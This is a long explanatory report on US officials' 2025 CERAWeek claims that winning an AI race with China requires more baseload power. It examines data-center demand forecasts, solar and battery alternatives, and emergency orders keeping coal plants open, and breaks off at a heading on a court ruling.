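# Doug Burgum's CERAWeek 2025 remarks on AI, power demand and China

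## What Burgum and Wright said in Houston and how it was reported

On Wednesday 12 March 2025, the US secretary of the interior, Doug Burgum, told the CERAWeek energy conference in Houston, "The only way we win the AI arms race with China is if we ..." The Malaysian newspaper The Star published the quote in *Energy bosses shrug off DeepSeek to focus on powering AI boom*, a story reprinted from Bloomberg. Two days earlier, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had ended his own speech at the conference with a similar point. He said the country had the talent and the companies to win, "but all that won't matter if we can't deliver the energy", according to the text the Department of Energy published as *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Delivers Keynote Remarks at CERAWeek 2025* (2025).

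Before joining the cabinet, Burgum sold his company, Great Plains Software, to Microsoft for $1.1 billion in 2001 and later governed North Dakota, a large producer of oil and coal. As interior secretary, he oversees nearly a fifth of the lands and waters of the United States. Wright had run Liberty Energy, an oilfield services company, and sat on the board of Oklo, a nuclear startup. Burgum also chaired the National Energy Dominance Council, which President Trump set up in the White House in 2025 to raise US energy production, and Wright was his deputy. Burgum's interest in electricity owes more to the council than to his work managing land at the Interior Department. Ben Geman, an energy reporter at Axios, said on the Center on Global Energy Policy's podcast *At CERAWeek, Mixed Responses to Trump 2.0* that early White House talk about the council dealt more with power for data centers than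 with drilling for oil.

CERAWeek is a conference that the data and consulting company S&P Global holds in Houston every year. The 2025 meeting, the 43rd, ran from 10 to 14 March. Estimates of attendance range from 8,000 to 10,000 people, who came from oil companies, utilities, banks, technology companies and governments. Tickets cost about $10,000. The conference chair was Daniel Yergin, an energy historian and vice chairman of S&P Global, who interviews the main speakers on stage.

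### The week in order

On Sunday 9 March, before either man gave a speech, Burgum and Wright had a private dinner with a group of chief executives, including those of TotalEnergies, Occidental Petroleum and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan. One guest told Axios (2025) that the table had talked a good deal about the AI race between the US and China.

Wright opened the main conference at 8:40 on Monday morning and then took questions from reporters. Burgum told Bloomberg Television in an interview the same day that the government had to keep every coal plant open. On Tuesday he spoke at a breakfast for the National Association of Manufacturers, where he promised low taxes and less red tape, according to NAM's *Burgum Talks Taxes, Permitting and More*. He gave his main address at the Wednesday lunch, at one o'clock. CERAWeek's *CW25 executive conference*, the official program, lists Wright's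 and Burgum's sessions two days apart, each with Yergin. A photograph in RTO Insider's *Trump Cabinet Members Ding Climate Change at CERAWeek 2025* (2025) shows Burgum and Yergin talking on stage.

### How much of each speech survives

The Energy Department posted Wright's keynote in full. The text looks like a transcript of what he said, not a script, because it has false starts and the name of the Delfin gas export terminal is written as "Delphi".

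No full transcript of Burgum's address appears to be public. The Department of the Interior's weekly video, *This Week at Interior March 14, 2025* (2025), covers the Houston trip in a few lines that mention mining and offshore energy but not AI. Bloomberg quoted from an advance copy of his script in a preview, which ran as Energy Connects' *US Interior Chief Pitches Resources on Federal Lands as Assets Worth Trillions* (2025), but those quotations show only what he planned to say. The only sources for what he did say are the reporters in the room, and their versions sometimes differ. CNBC and Politico, for example, give slightly different wording around his call to "unleash America's balance sheet." The quotations are therefore probably accurate in their key phrases but not word for word, and nobody recorded the order of his subjects.

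There is little direct evidence of what Burgum said about AI. Bloomberg quoted two sentences, while Reuters quoted only the phrase "AI arms race" and paraphrased the rest. CNBC reported that Burgum named China winning the AI race as one of two existential threats to the country, but that is the reporter's summary, and the word "existential" is not in quotation marks.

### Burgum's address

Most of the address was about land and money. Burgum argued that the government should treat federal land, with its oil, gas, minerals, timber and grazing, as a company treats its assets, and should weigh their value against a national debt of about $36 trillion. *Burgum says public lands are 'national assets'* (Plautz, 2025) quotes him as saying that the Interior Department, if it were a company, would have the "largest balance sheet in the world, bar none". He also claimed that publishing the total would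 by itself lower the interest rate on ten-year government debt. He attacked the Biden administration for closing land to development, and asked whether that had been "a theft of trillions of dollars" from every American. *Trillion Dollar Return on Public Lands*, a commentary by PEER, an environmental group that opposes him, quotes the question.

Richards (2025), in *4 things to know about Doug Burgum's 'balance sheet' pitch*, asked two economists about the balance-sheet idea, James Stock of Harvard and Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office. Both were skeptical. They said that a company's assets reassure lenders because lenders can seize them, but buying a Treasury bond gives no claim on public land. The bond market is reassured by the government's power to tax. Energy production on federal land and waters brought in $16 billion in the 2024 fiscal year,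 while interest on the debt cost about $800 billion. Stock thought the administration might double that income, which would still cover only 4 percent of the interest.

Burgum extended the idea of a balance sheet to his audience, saying that a business does not regard those who send it revenue as enemies. "They were the customer," he said, according to *Trump administration sends a clear message to the oil and gas industry* (2025), a CNBC report on NBC Miami's site. He also told the industry "thank you", which he thought it had not heard from a Biden official. *Drill more, mine more on public lands, US interior secretary urges* (Gardner and Scheyder, 2025), a Reuters report, quotes him telling the room "We love you!" and adding "mine, baby, mine" to Trump's slogan about drilling. He believed that the administration could undo between 20 and 30 percent of the country's regulations, and that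 this would sharply cut the cost of producing oil. He also said that sanctions on Iran could end its funding of "terror groups". Apart from the words "terror groups", the reporters paraphrased his claims about regulations and sanctions. No report of the speech explains how he arrived at his percentages.

Burgum brought up China at least twice in the speech. On minerals, he said that the United States had put itself at "incredible risk" by letting a major competitor control 80 percent of the processing of critical minerals, a group that includes lithium and nickel. On AI, Bloomberg quotes him as saying, after the sentence about electricity, that the Chinese were moving "at a speed that would suggest we are in a serious cyberwar", though he may have said more between the two sentences. Reuters reports that Burgum wanted more transmission capacity as well as more generation, a detail missing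 from Bloomberg. According to CNBC, he and Wright both argued that wind and solar could not meet the new demand from AI and from a revival of manufacturing, but it quotes only Wright on this point.

Burgum had not always talked about energy this way. Cipher's *CERAWeek revisited* (2025) pointed out that he approved many wind projects as governor. It also reported that he told the audience the states that had "unleashed low-cost energy" were the ones thriving.

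### Wright's keynote

Wright's speech was mainly a defense of natural gas and an attack on Biden's climate policy. He called himself a "climate realist" and described warming as a side effect of building the modern world. He said gas supplies a quarter of the world's primary energy, meaning energy before it is converted into electricity or motion, while wind and solar supply about 3 percent. He acknowledged that others give a higher figure for wind and solar by counting the fuel a conventional plant would have burned to make the same electricity, but he rejected that adjustment. He argued that the world needs far more energy because a billion people use an average of 13 barrels of oil a year each and the other seven billion use 3. He also announced an approval for the Delfin terminal.

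AI takes up roughly the last fifth of the text. Wright began with what the technology might do for drug discovery, fusion and the national laboratories, then turned to defense, where he said its effects were likely to be "transformative". For that reason, he said, it was "simply critical that America leads the AI race". He presented energy as the obstacle. He called AI "an energy-intensive manufacturing industry" that turns electricity into intelligence, and said that "the more energy invested, the more intelligence produced." He argued that people's demand for intelligence has no limit, so the demand for energy will have no limit either.

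He then said that American electricity prices had risen over 20 percent in four years while demand grew only about 2 percent. Because prices had climbed that fast with demand nearly flat, he expected a "train wreck" once demand began to grow quickly. He said avoiding one would take regulatory change, a great deal of private capital and new partnerships.

The two men's arguments overlap but are not identical. The rivalry with China is much more explicit in what survives of Burgum's speech. Wright did not speak of an arms race, and he did not name China in his passage on AI, though he had said earlier that it uses nearly three times as much energy in manufacturing as the United States. Wright also gave a reason why more electricity should mean better AI, while Burgum, in the sentences quoted, assumes that it does.

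Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, qualified Wright's reason on the same stage about an hour later. Webb and Plautz (2025) report in *CERAWeek* that she said data centers had increased their work by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018 while their energy use rose by about 6 percent. Those figures predate the current AI boom, so they do not refute Wright, but they show that computing can grow without an equal rise in electricity use. At his press conference, Wright acknowledged that gas exports and gas-fired power for data centers would both grow rapidly, and said he did not want exports to raise prices for Americans. His answer was to produce more gas and let the market sort it out.

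Wright put no number on the electricity that AI would need, but others at the conference did. Jenny Yang, who heads power research at S&P Global, said that utilities expected data centers alone to add as much demand by 2030 as the entire main Texas power market. Such forecasts are usually of load, the power that customers draw from the grid at a given moment, which on this scale is measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a cluster of data centers that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. A country can have plenty of energy over the year and still run short of power on a hot afternoon, so the condition "if we have electricity" depends on both.

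### The coverage and the mood in the hall

News outlets emphasized different parts of Burgum's remarks. Reuters led with drilling and mining on public land and gave AI one sentence, well down the story. CNBC led with his message to oil executives that they were the customer. Politico's energy service, E&E News, opened with land as a way to pay down the national debt. Bloomberg spread its coverage over three pieces. Its preview was about the balance sheet, and the Monday interview became a story about coal, Bloomberg Law's *US Considers Emergency Powers to Restart Closed Coal Plants* (2025). The sentence about the arms race appeared in a third piece, on the industry's confidence in demand from AI.

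Only that third piece, from Bloomberg, preserved Burgum's sentence, and it was mainly about how executives in Houston viewed the forecasts of soaring power demand. In January the Chinese startup DeepSeek had released a chatbot that reportedly needed a fraction of the electricity of its American rivals, and investors had begun to doubt those forecasts. Bloomberg's reporters found that the executives had put those doubts aside, and they used Burgum's line as their first example. They also quoted Michael Smith of the gas exporter Freeport LNG, who was less sure. He said demand usually follows trend lines, but "AI is a whole new animal".

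Coverage of Wright's speech also tended to lead with subjects other than AI. In the Energy Department's roundup of the coverage, *Secretary Wright Powers up American Energy at CERAWeek & the Houston Rodeo* (2025), the Fox News and New York Times headlines were about climate change and the Oil & Gas Journal's was about the Delfin terminal. E&E News, however, opened its Monday report with electricity for AI. Semafor's *Trump's Big Oil bear hug won't help the AI race* also covered AI, but focused on the dissent of John Ketchum, head of the power company NextEra.

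Jason Bordoff, who hosted the podcast with Geman, heard the audience greet the two secretaries with applause, shouts and even whistles. Ryan Lance, the chief executive of ConocoPhillips, called them the best energy team the country had seen in decades. Executives were much less cheerful in private, according to the Bloomberg columnist Javier Blas, Bordoff's other guest. They told him that they feared slower growth and had only just understood that Trump really did want oil at around $50 a barrel, a price at which many shale producers would struggle. One had thought Wright represented the industry but decided in Houston that he represented Trump.

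Blas did not name his sources, but Geman had heard much the same. Their sources were gloomy about oil prices and tariffs, which has little bearing on whether Burgum was right about electricity. Blas's observation that some of the utilities in Houston had played down the most exuberant forecasts of power demand is more relevant.

Burgum repeated the point on Wednesday 19 March, when he and Wright spoke to reporters outside the White House after Trump had met a group of oil and gas executives. "Right now, we're in an AI arms race with China," Burgum said, in E&E News' *Trump officials look to speed up permits after oil and gas meeting*. This time he also specified the kind of electricity he meant. He said China was adding "baseload", meaning plants that can run around the clock, while the United States had been shutting it down.

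## Whether AI data centers need fossil and nuclear baseload

Burgum had tied baseload to the race with China two months before CERAWeek. At his Senate confirmation hearing on 16 January 2025, Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, asked him to speed up permits for three coal mines. Burgum replied that the country was short of electricity, especially baseload, and said, "Without baseload, we are going to lose the AI arms race to China." The hearing transcript, *Burgum Nomination* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025), records his views on the subject far more fully than anything that survives from CERAWeek.

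The argument that he and Wright made has four steps:

- AI will add a great deal of load. Both men said so, and most of the executives in Houston agreed.
- That load runs day and night. Data center developers said this, according to Webb and Plautz, and the two secretaries seem to have taken it for granted.
- Wind, solar and batteries cannot serve it. Wright came closest to saying this outright. Burgum called wind and solar "intermittent and unreliable" and said batteries were not ready.
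- Gas, coal and nuclear plants must therefore do the job. Burgum spoke up for coal at the hearing and Wright for gas in Houston. Wright also made the case there for nuclear power, promising a "long-awaited American nuclear renaissance".

Burgum's position on batteries was milder than his line about China suggests. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, asked him whether renewables plus battery storage amounted to baseload. "Yes, that is certainly the future," he said, but he thought storage was "still a few years out" from working at grid scale. Until then, he said, the country would need two systems. His objection was about timing, and later evidence can test it.

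The Associated Press story on the hearing, *Trump's interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more* (Brown, McDermott and Dura, 2025), does not mention that exchange. It does report an objection from Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, who said military leaders regard climate change as a cause of instability and war. Her point is a reason not to burn more coal for national security, but it does not settle whether data centers need the power.

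### Three meanings of baseload

Strictly, baseload is the minimum level of electricity demand. Utilities traditionally met that demand with nuclear reactors and large coal plants, which are expensive to build but cheap to run, so they pay off only if they run nearly all the time. People came to call those plants baseload too. Burgum seems to also mean power that is available whenever customers want it, whatever the weather. The usual term for that is dispatchable power, which operators can turn up or down as needed.

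Some plants fit one meaning and not another. A reactor runs constantly but can't supply extra power during a heat wave. A gas turbine built for peak demand may run only a few hundred hours a year, but it is available on call. A battery is also available on call, but only while it has charge.

Steady demand also does not require a plant that runs steadily. A grid must balance supply and demand at every moment, but it can do so with wind in one hour and gas in the next. Because data centers run all night, they need power to be available in every hour. This is an argument for dispatchable power, but it does not show that data centers need plants that run all night.

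### A one-gigawatt example

A data center that draws a steady 1 GW uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. The solar capacity needed to generate that much depends on the capacity factor, which is a plant's annual output as a share of what it would produce if it ran at full power all year.

American solar farms generate about 23 percent of what they would at full output all year. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), a forecast from the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency in Wright's department, puts solar at 7 percent of US generation in 2025, or roughly 300 terawatt-hours. The country had an average of about 151 GW of solar that year, based on the totals in pv magazine's *US adds 26.6 GW of solar in 2025 as renewables dominate* (2026). At full output all year, that much solar would have produced about 1,320 terawatt-hours.

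Dividing 1 GW by 0.23 gives about 4.3 GW of panels. On an average day those panels produce 24 gigawatt-hours, which is what the data center uses. But around noon they can produce four times what it needs, and at night they produce nothing. If the panels power the data center for ten hours, batteries could cover the other 14 if they held 14 gigawatt-hours, ignoring losses. A typical grid battery can run at full power for about four hours, so the company would need around 3.5 GW of them. Without the batteries, it could still truthfully say that it buys as much solar energy in a year as it uses, while gas and coal plants powered its servers at night.

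Several days in a row with little sun are harder to cover than an ordinary night. The same panels produce much less in December than in June, and a week with almost no sun would require up to 168 gigawatt-hours of storage, twelve times the capacity of the overnight battery. Few owners would pay for a battery that size and rarely use it. They would do better to add wind, which often blows at night, or to draw on a gas plant that runs for a few weeks a year. That plant would be essential, but it would not run constantly as a baseload plant does. A data center with its own gas plant or reactor also needs backup, because gas plants break down and reactors stop to refuel.

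Data centers can also move some of their computing to other times or places. Ruth Porat of Alphabet told CERAWeek that Google could shift work "by hour or by data center around a crisis" to help the grid, Webb and Plautz report. That could be valuable on the few afternoons a year when a grid is close to its limit, because each gigawatt a data center gives up then is a gigawatt of generating capacity that nobody has to build. It would help much less on ordinary nights. A data center that ran only during the ten sunny hours of the day would need 2.4 times as many chips to do the same work, and AI chips are too expensive to leave idle for most of the day. Porat gave no figure for how much work Google could move.

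### Wright's evidence

Wright's 3 percent for wind and solar is their share of the world's primary energy, but American data centers run on American electricity. Wind produced 11 percent of that electricity and solar 7 percent in 2025, according to EIA, which expects 11 and 8 percent for 2026. Together they matched nuclear power, at 18 percent, and exceeded coal, at 17 percent. Gas produced far more, at 40 percent, a little below the 43 percent Wright gave. The 3 percent figure is a fair measure of how much of the world's energy use wind and solar have yet to reach, but it is almost irrelevant to whether they can power data centers.

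Wright's most quoted sentence has a similar problem. He said there was "simply no physical way" for wind, solar and batteries to replace "the myriad uses of natural gas". In the Department of Energy's text, he had just listed those uses: nitrogen fertilizer, home heating, petrochemicals, heat for making steel, cement, semiconductors and many other materials, and, last, electricity. He may well be right that batteries cannot replace gas as a raw material for fertilizer, but that is a separate question from whether they can help power a data center.

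In the speech, Wright made one claim that bears directly on the grid, which was that prices had gone up and stability had gone down wherever wind and solar had grown significantly. He gave no figures and named no grid. Burgum's own state, North Dakota, is an awkward case for this claim. Angus King, the Maine independent, pointed out at the hearing that the state got about 36 percent of its electricity from wind, and Burgum, who had just praised the state's economy, agreed that its wind was valuable. He added that it exports most of that power, so North Dakota is not a clear test of the claim either.

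### Ketchum's objection and the replies

Ketchum of NextEra argued in Houston that gas was now the slow and expensive choice. He said the United States had built 175 GW of renewables over the previous five years and only 13 GW of gas. A new gas plant took about five years to bring online. His company had opened one in Fort Lauderdale in 2022 for $785 per kilowatt, and he said the same plant would now cost $2,400 per kilowatt. He told Semafor that the cost of turbines and the skilled labor to install them had tripled in two years, and that renewables with batteries were the cheapest and fastest way to serve data centers. He still saw a role for gas, but told Bloomberg that it could supply only about 16 percent, or some 74 GW, of the 460 GW the country would need by 2030, as Cipher reported.

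Comparing 175 GW of renewables with 13 GW of new gas plants overstates the renewables' advantage, because a gigawatt of solar produces much less over a year than a gigawatt of gas can. Even if all 175 GW performed only as well as solar, they would still average about 40 GW, three times what the new gas plants could produce at full capacity. On a still winter night, though, the gas plants could produce more than the renewables. Ketchum also gave no price in his published remarks for solar with enough batteries to power a data center overnight, which would settle his dispute with Wright over cost.

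Austin Knight, Chevron's vice president of hydrogen, disagreed with Ketchum at the same Semafor event. He said gas could compete on both speed and price if a company planned ahead and controlled more of the supply chain. He also said hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, wanted reliable power from sellers they could trust. Semafor's account includes no costs or dates from Knight to compare with Ketchum's. Mike Wirth, Chevron's chief executive, said on the main stage that intermittent generation had already made supply less reliable.

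All three men had a commercial interest in the question. NextEra builds more wind and solar than any other American company, though it also owns gas plants. Chevron produces gas, and in January 2025 it announced a venture with the investment firm Engine No. 1 to build gas-fired generators for data centers, possibly with no connection to the grid. The buyers seemed less particular about where their power came from. Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock said technology companies had insisted on renewables four years earlier and preferred them two years later, but "today they care about power".

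Mark Christie, who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the regulator of wholesale power markets, also thought the answer was gas, though he had no plants to sell. According to S&P Global's *CERAWEEK HIGHLIGHTS* (2025), he cited a forecast of up to 40 GW of new data center demand in the territory of one Virginia utility, Dominion. That is nearly a quarter of the record peak demand on the entire PJM grid, which serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. He said "we have to have the generating resources" to meet this demand, and that those would be combined-cycle gas plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam.

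Christie was concerned about reliability and Ketchum about cost and speed, so both could be right. A region can need more gas plants for the hours when power is scarcest and still get most of its new energy from solar.

Before a plant can connect to the grid, it must join a queue for technical studies. Burgum and NextEra drew opposite conclusions from this queue. Burgum told the Senate that it was 95 percent intermittent and only 5 percent baseload, which he took as proof that subsidies had tilted the system. Rebecca Kujawa, who ran NextEra's renewables business, said in Houston that two terawatts of projects were waiting and that officials should let them through faster. Many queued projects never get built, so the queue is better evidence of what developers want to build than of what the grid will receive.

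### How much load has arrived

The claim that AI would add a lot of load has held up better than the rest of the argument. At the time of CERAWeek, the latest federal study projected that data centers would use up to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, with about three times their 2023 load. Private forecasts have climbed since then. BloombergNEF, a research firm, raised its forecast of data center demand by 2035 from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December. *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (Axios, 2025) noted that Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, among others, expected even more. By July 2026, BloombergNEF had raised its forecast to 194 GW. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) calculated that this was roughly two and a half times the first figure, in 15 months.

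The biggest reason for the latest increase was another 101 GW of projects that developers had announced since December, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). Announcements are an unreliable basis for a forecast because developers sometimes propose the same project to several utilities but build it only once.

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), estimated demand from planned shipments of computing equipment and the power each device uses. They expect data centers to use 11.8 percent of US electricity in 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Their central estimate is 649 terawatt-hours, equal to a constant 74 GW. The research institute EPRI, in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), expects a share of 9 to 17 percent in 2030,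 up from 4 to 5 percent today, and its range is 60 percent higher than its previous one. The two teams used different methods but reached similar ranges, and both expect the share to at least double by 2030.

Measurements of present demand are less consistent. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that the grid power supplied to data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency, rose 25 percent in 2025 to about 64.4 GW, more than S&P's analysts had forecast. If data centers drew that much around the clock, they would use about 13 percent of the country's electricity, well above EPRI's figure of 4 to 5 percent. S&P's figure is probably closer to the sites' maximum draw than to their average. A utility that builds enough to supply the full rated capacity of its data centers will build too much.

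National electricity demand has grown modestly so far. The EIA expects total US consumption to rise 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, with faster growth in the commercial sector, which includes data centers, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The strain is local and is worst in places like Virginia.

### What developers have built

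Since Burgum's hearing, most new capacity has been solar and batteries. Developers added 53 GW in total in 2025, the most since 2002, including 27.2 GW of solar and 15 GW of batteries, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). They planned another 86 GW for 2026, including 6.3 GW of gas. In June, analysts at S&P Global (2026) thought more than 70 GW was realistic for the year, with much the same mix.

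| Technology | Planned for 2026, EIA in February (GW) | Expected for 2026, S&P Global in June (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 38 |
| Batteries | 24 | 22 |
| Wind | 11.8 | 11 |
| Gas | 6.3 | 7 |

Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar* reviewed the 368 US power plants that opened between January and June 2026. Solar added 11.5 GW of capacity, batteries 8.2 GW and all fossil fuels 2.7 GW, according to a summary of the article, Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* (2026). These figures may omit private generators like those Chevron planned, which never connect to the grid. They also reflect decisions companies made years ago. With a five-year lead time, a gas plant ordered because of Wright's speech would not open until 2030.

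Burgum told the Senate that battery storage was a few years away from grid scale, a forecast that has held up poorly. EIA counts more than 40 GW of batteries added over the five years to the end of 2025, so about 25 GW was already running when he spoke. Walton (2026) reports that another 26 GW or more could follow in 2027, and that EIA expects renewables to meet most of the rise in power demand as coal burn declines.

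Battery storage still lags behind solar, though. Only 18 percent of American solar capacity has batteries on site, according to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026). Batteries elsewhere on the grid can also store solar power for use at night, so that figure understates what storage contributes. But wherever they are located, batteries cannot power a grid through a week with little sun or wind.

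The best recent evidence for Burgum comes from PJM, whose grid serves the biggest cluster of data centers in the world. Each year PJM holds an auction in which it pays plants to commit to being available in a future year. The auction for 2028/2029 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs for reliability, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours* (2026). That is nearly the output of seven large power plants. The shortage is of power available when supply is tightest. New gas plants would help to fill it, and so would batteries or data centers that agreed to cut back for a few hours.

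Prices and policy will largely determine which power sources developers choose. The research firm Rhodium Group modeled the choice in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026). In its main scenario, higher demand from data centers more than doubles the solar that developers add each year in the early 2030s. Under conditions that favor fossil fuels, developers mostly add gas to meet the extra demand. The solar growth in the main scenario could not occur if wind, solar and batteries were physically unable to serve data centers.

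Nuclear power fits the round-the-clock description best, and some technology companies want it because it is carbon-free, a reason Wright did not give. Google aims to run on carbon-free energy every hour of the day, and Lucy Tian, its head of clean energy, said in Houston that its modeling showed it would need "clean firm resources like nuclear" alongside wind and solar. Amazon and Google also joined a pledge that week to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. But reactors are slow to build. Meta signed agreements with three nuclear companies in January 2026 for 6.6 GW, but not all of it will be online until 2035, according to The Star's *At 'Davos of energy', AI looks to gas* (2026), an AFP report from the next CERAWeek. In the same report, Laurent Ruseckas of S&P Global called gas the only way to get power quickly, while Mark Brownstein of the Environmental Defense Fund doubted that gas would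 play as large a part as many predict.

Burgum told the Senate that the AI revolution would happen during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. A gas plant ordered during CERAWeek would open about a year after that, by Ketchum's estimate, and a new reactor would open even later. If Burgum's timetable was right, the fossil and nuclear plants that could make a difference were mostly ones that already existed, and many of those burned coal.

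## Keeping coal plants open under emergency powers

Burgum's most specific proposal in Houston concerned those coal plants. In his Monday interview with Alix Steel of Bloomberg Television, he cited the national energy emergency that Trump declared in January and said, "we've got to keep every coal plant open." Of the units that owners had already shut down, he said, "we need to bring those back."

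A coal plant due to close next month still has its crew, coal, permits and grid connection, so the government only has to stop the owner from closing it. Reopening a unit that closed ten years ago may require replacing all of these, or rebuilding the unit if the owner has torn it down.

Bloomberg Law described the idea in the context of coal's long decline. Coal supplied more than half of American electricity in 2000 but only about 15 percent by the time Burgum spoke. Owners retired about 770 coal units in that period, mainly because gas was cheaper and to a lesser extent because of renewables. America's Power, a trade group for coal-burning utilities and mining companies, said another 120 plants were due to close within five years, partly because environmental rules had made them uneconomic. Burgum blamed Biden-era policies for the threat to the grid, but coal's decline began long before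 Biden took office, so those policies can explain only part of it.

Laurie Williams of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, called the retired plants "expensive, polluting dinosaurs" and said that restarting them would raise electricity bills. The administration responded by citing reliability, and Wright has argued ever since that coal plants keep the power on when there is no wind or sun. Both sides could be right, because a plant can be too expensive for an ordinary day and still be valuable in a winter storm. Their real disagreement is over whether that backup is worth its price, and who should decide.

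### How a Section 202(c) order works

The president's declaration does not by itself keep any plant open. For that the administration has used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935 and depends on a separate finding by the energy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains the power in detail. In outline, an order works like this:

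1. The secretary finds that an emergency exists. The causes listed in the law are a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, of power plants or lines, or of fuel or water, and "other causes".
2. The secretary orders the owner, the grid operator or both to keep the plant available. Available does not mean running. Many of the recent orders call for economic dispatch, in which the operator uses the cheapest plants first, so an expensive coal plant can sit fully staffed and idle.
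3. If running the plant would break environmental rules, the order overrides them, but only for the hours needed to meet the emergency. Orders of this kind last up to 90 days.
4. After 90 days the secretary can renew the order, and the law sets no limit on the number of renewals.
5. The owner asks FERC for permission to recover its costs from electricity customers. Opponents can ask the Energy Department to reconsider, and then sue.

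Earlier secretaries mostly used the power for short crises. Of the 39 events that led to orders between 2000 and October 2026, 23 were storms, heat waves or other weather. In September 2023, one order let 17 generating units in Texas exceed pollution limits for four hours a day on two days. When the department wrote its rules for these orders in 1981, it said utilities could turn to it in an unexpected shortage but had to solve long-term problems themselves.

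Some earlier emergencies also lasted more than a year. In the longest that the Congressional Research Service found, the department let two Virginia coal units run in breach of mercury limits for 630 days, from June 2017 to March 2019, while a new transmission facility was under construction. The orders for the Campbell plant in Michigan will also have covered 630 days when the current one expires in February 2027. But the department issued the Virginia orders in response to a request, and the need for them would end once the new facility was finished. The Campbell orders appear to have been issued without a request and to have no similar end point.

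### Seven plants

A month after the interview, on 8 April 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Energy Department to identify the plants critical to each region's grid and to use every legal means, including section 202(c), to keep them on the grid. The first order to a plant about to retire went to Campbell on 23 May, eight days before it was due to close. Wright issued a second a week later for Eddystone in Pennsylvania, which burns gas and oil. Orders for four more coal plants followed in the second half of December, and for a fifth, Stanton in Florida, in June 2026. Most of the dates below come from the Department of Energy's logs, *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025) and *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

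| Plant | Fuel | First order | Orders | Latest order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | Coal | 23 May 2025 | 7 | 12 February 2027 |
| Eddystone units 3 and 4, Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | 30 May 2025 | 6 | 20 November 2026 |
| Centralia unit 2, Washington | Coal | 16 December 2025 | 4 | 11 December 2026 |
| Schahfer units 17 and 18, Indiana | Coal | 23 December 2025 | 4 | 18 December 2026 |
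| Culley unit 2, Indiana | Coal | 23 December 2025 | 4 | 18 December 2026 |
| Craig unit 1, Colorado | Coal | 30 December 2025 | 4 | 25 December 2026 |
| Stanton unit 1, Florida | Coal | 4 June 2026 | 3 | 28 February 2027 |

Wright has renewed each of these orders every time it came due. He renewed the four December orders in March, June and September 2026, and Campbell's in February, May, August and November. On the day Eddystone's sixth order expired, the Department of Energy announced another for the same region, presumably for the same plant (*Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic*, 2026).

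These seven plants account for only some of the orders. In the ten months to March 2026, the department issued more than 40 orders and extensions, more than in any comparable period in two decades, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*. Many of the others were traditional orders, issued when a utility or grid operator facing a storm or heat wave asks for permission to run its plants harder. Winter Storm Fern alone led to 20 orders in early 2026.

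Burgum had meanwhile turned his remark into a target, telling the first meeting of Trump's revived National Coal Council on 15 January 2026 that "the goal is 100% open" (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Officials Vow to Keep All US Coal Plants Running*, 2026). The department says it saved more than 17 GW of coal from going offline in 2025. Emergency orders cannot account for most of that capacity. They covered five coal plants that year, including Campbell, which has a capacity of about 1.6 GW. The other four would have to average nearly 4 GW each to make up the rest, and three of their orders cover only a single unit. Most of the 17 GW must therefore belong to owners who delayed closing for other reasons, which could include higher power prices as well as federal policy.

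Burgum's second claim has led to much less. None of the orders in the department's logs requires an owner to restart a retired coal unit. In its announcements, the department counts plants "saved" from closing but mentions no restarts. An owner could still restart a unit voluntarily, but a 90-day order is a poor basis for the investment. The Congressional Research Service doubts whether owners would make long-term investments even in working plants that depend on such orders.

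### What Campbell has cost

Campbell has the longest record and the best-documented costs. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent $248 million by June 2026, or $642,000 a day, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026). Earthjustice is a legal group that sued over the orders, but it took these figures from the company's financial filings. In September an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026), put the total at $259 million. By mid-November the company said it had spent more than $300 million, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026).

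In May, the company's lawyer gave the appeals court a far lower figure, a net cost of $43 million, according to Canary Media. The state of Michigan disputes that figure. "Net" probably means after subtracting the plant's revenue from selling power, but that deduction would be surprisingly large if the other totals are gross. Before the orders, Consumers Energy had planned to close the plant as part of a strategy to save its customers $600 million by 2040. If the true cost is close to $300 million, eighteen months of orders have cost about half of what the whole strategy was meant to save.

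Consumers Energy joined the court case to protect its right to recover the money from customers, and has not challenged the orders. In September, FERC was still considering how much the company could recover and from whom. Households and businesses across the Midwest will probably pay, including some in states that had no part in Michigan's decision to close the plant or Wright's decision to keep it open.

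### The court's ruling and Wright's response

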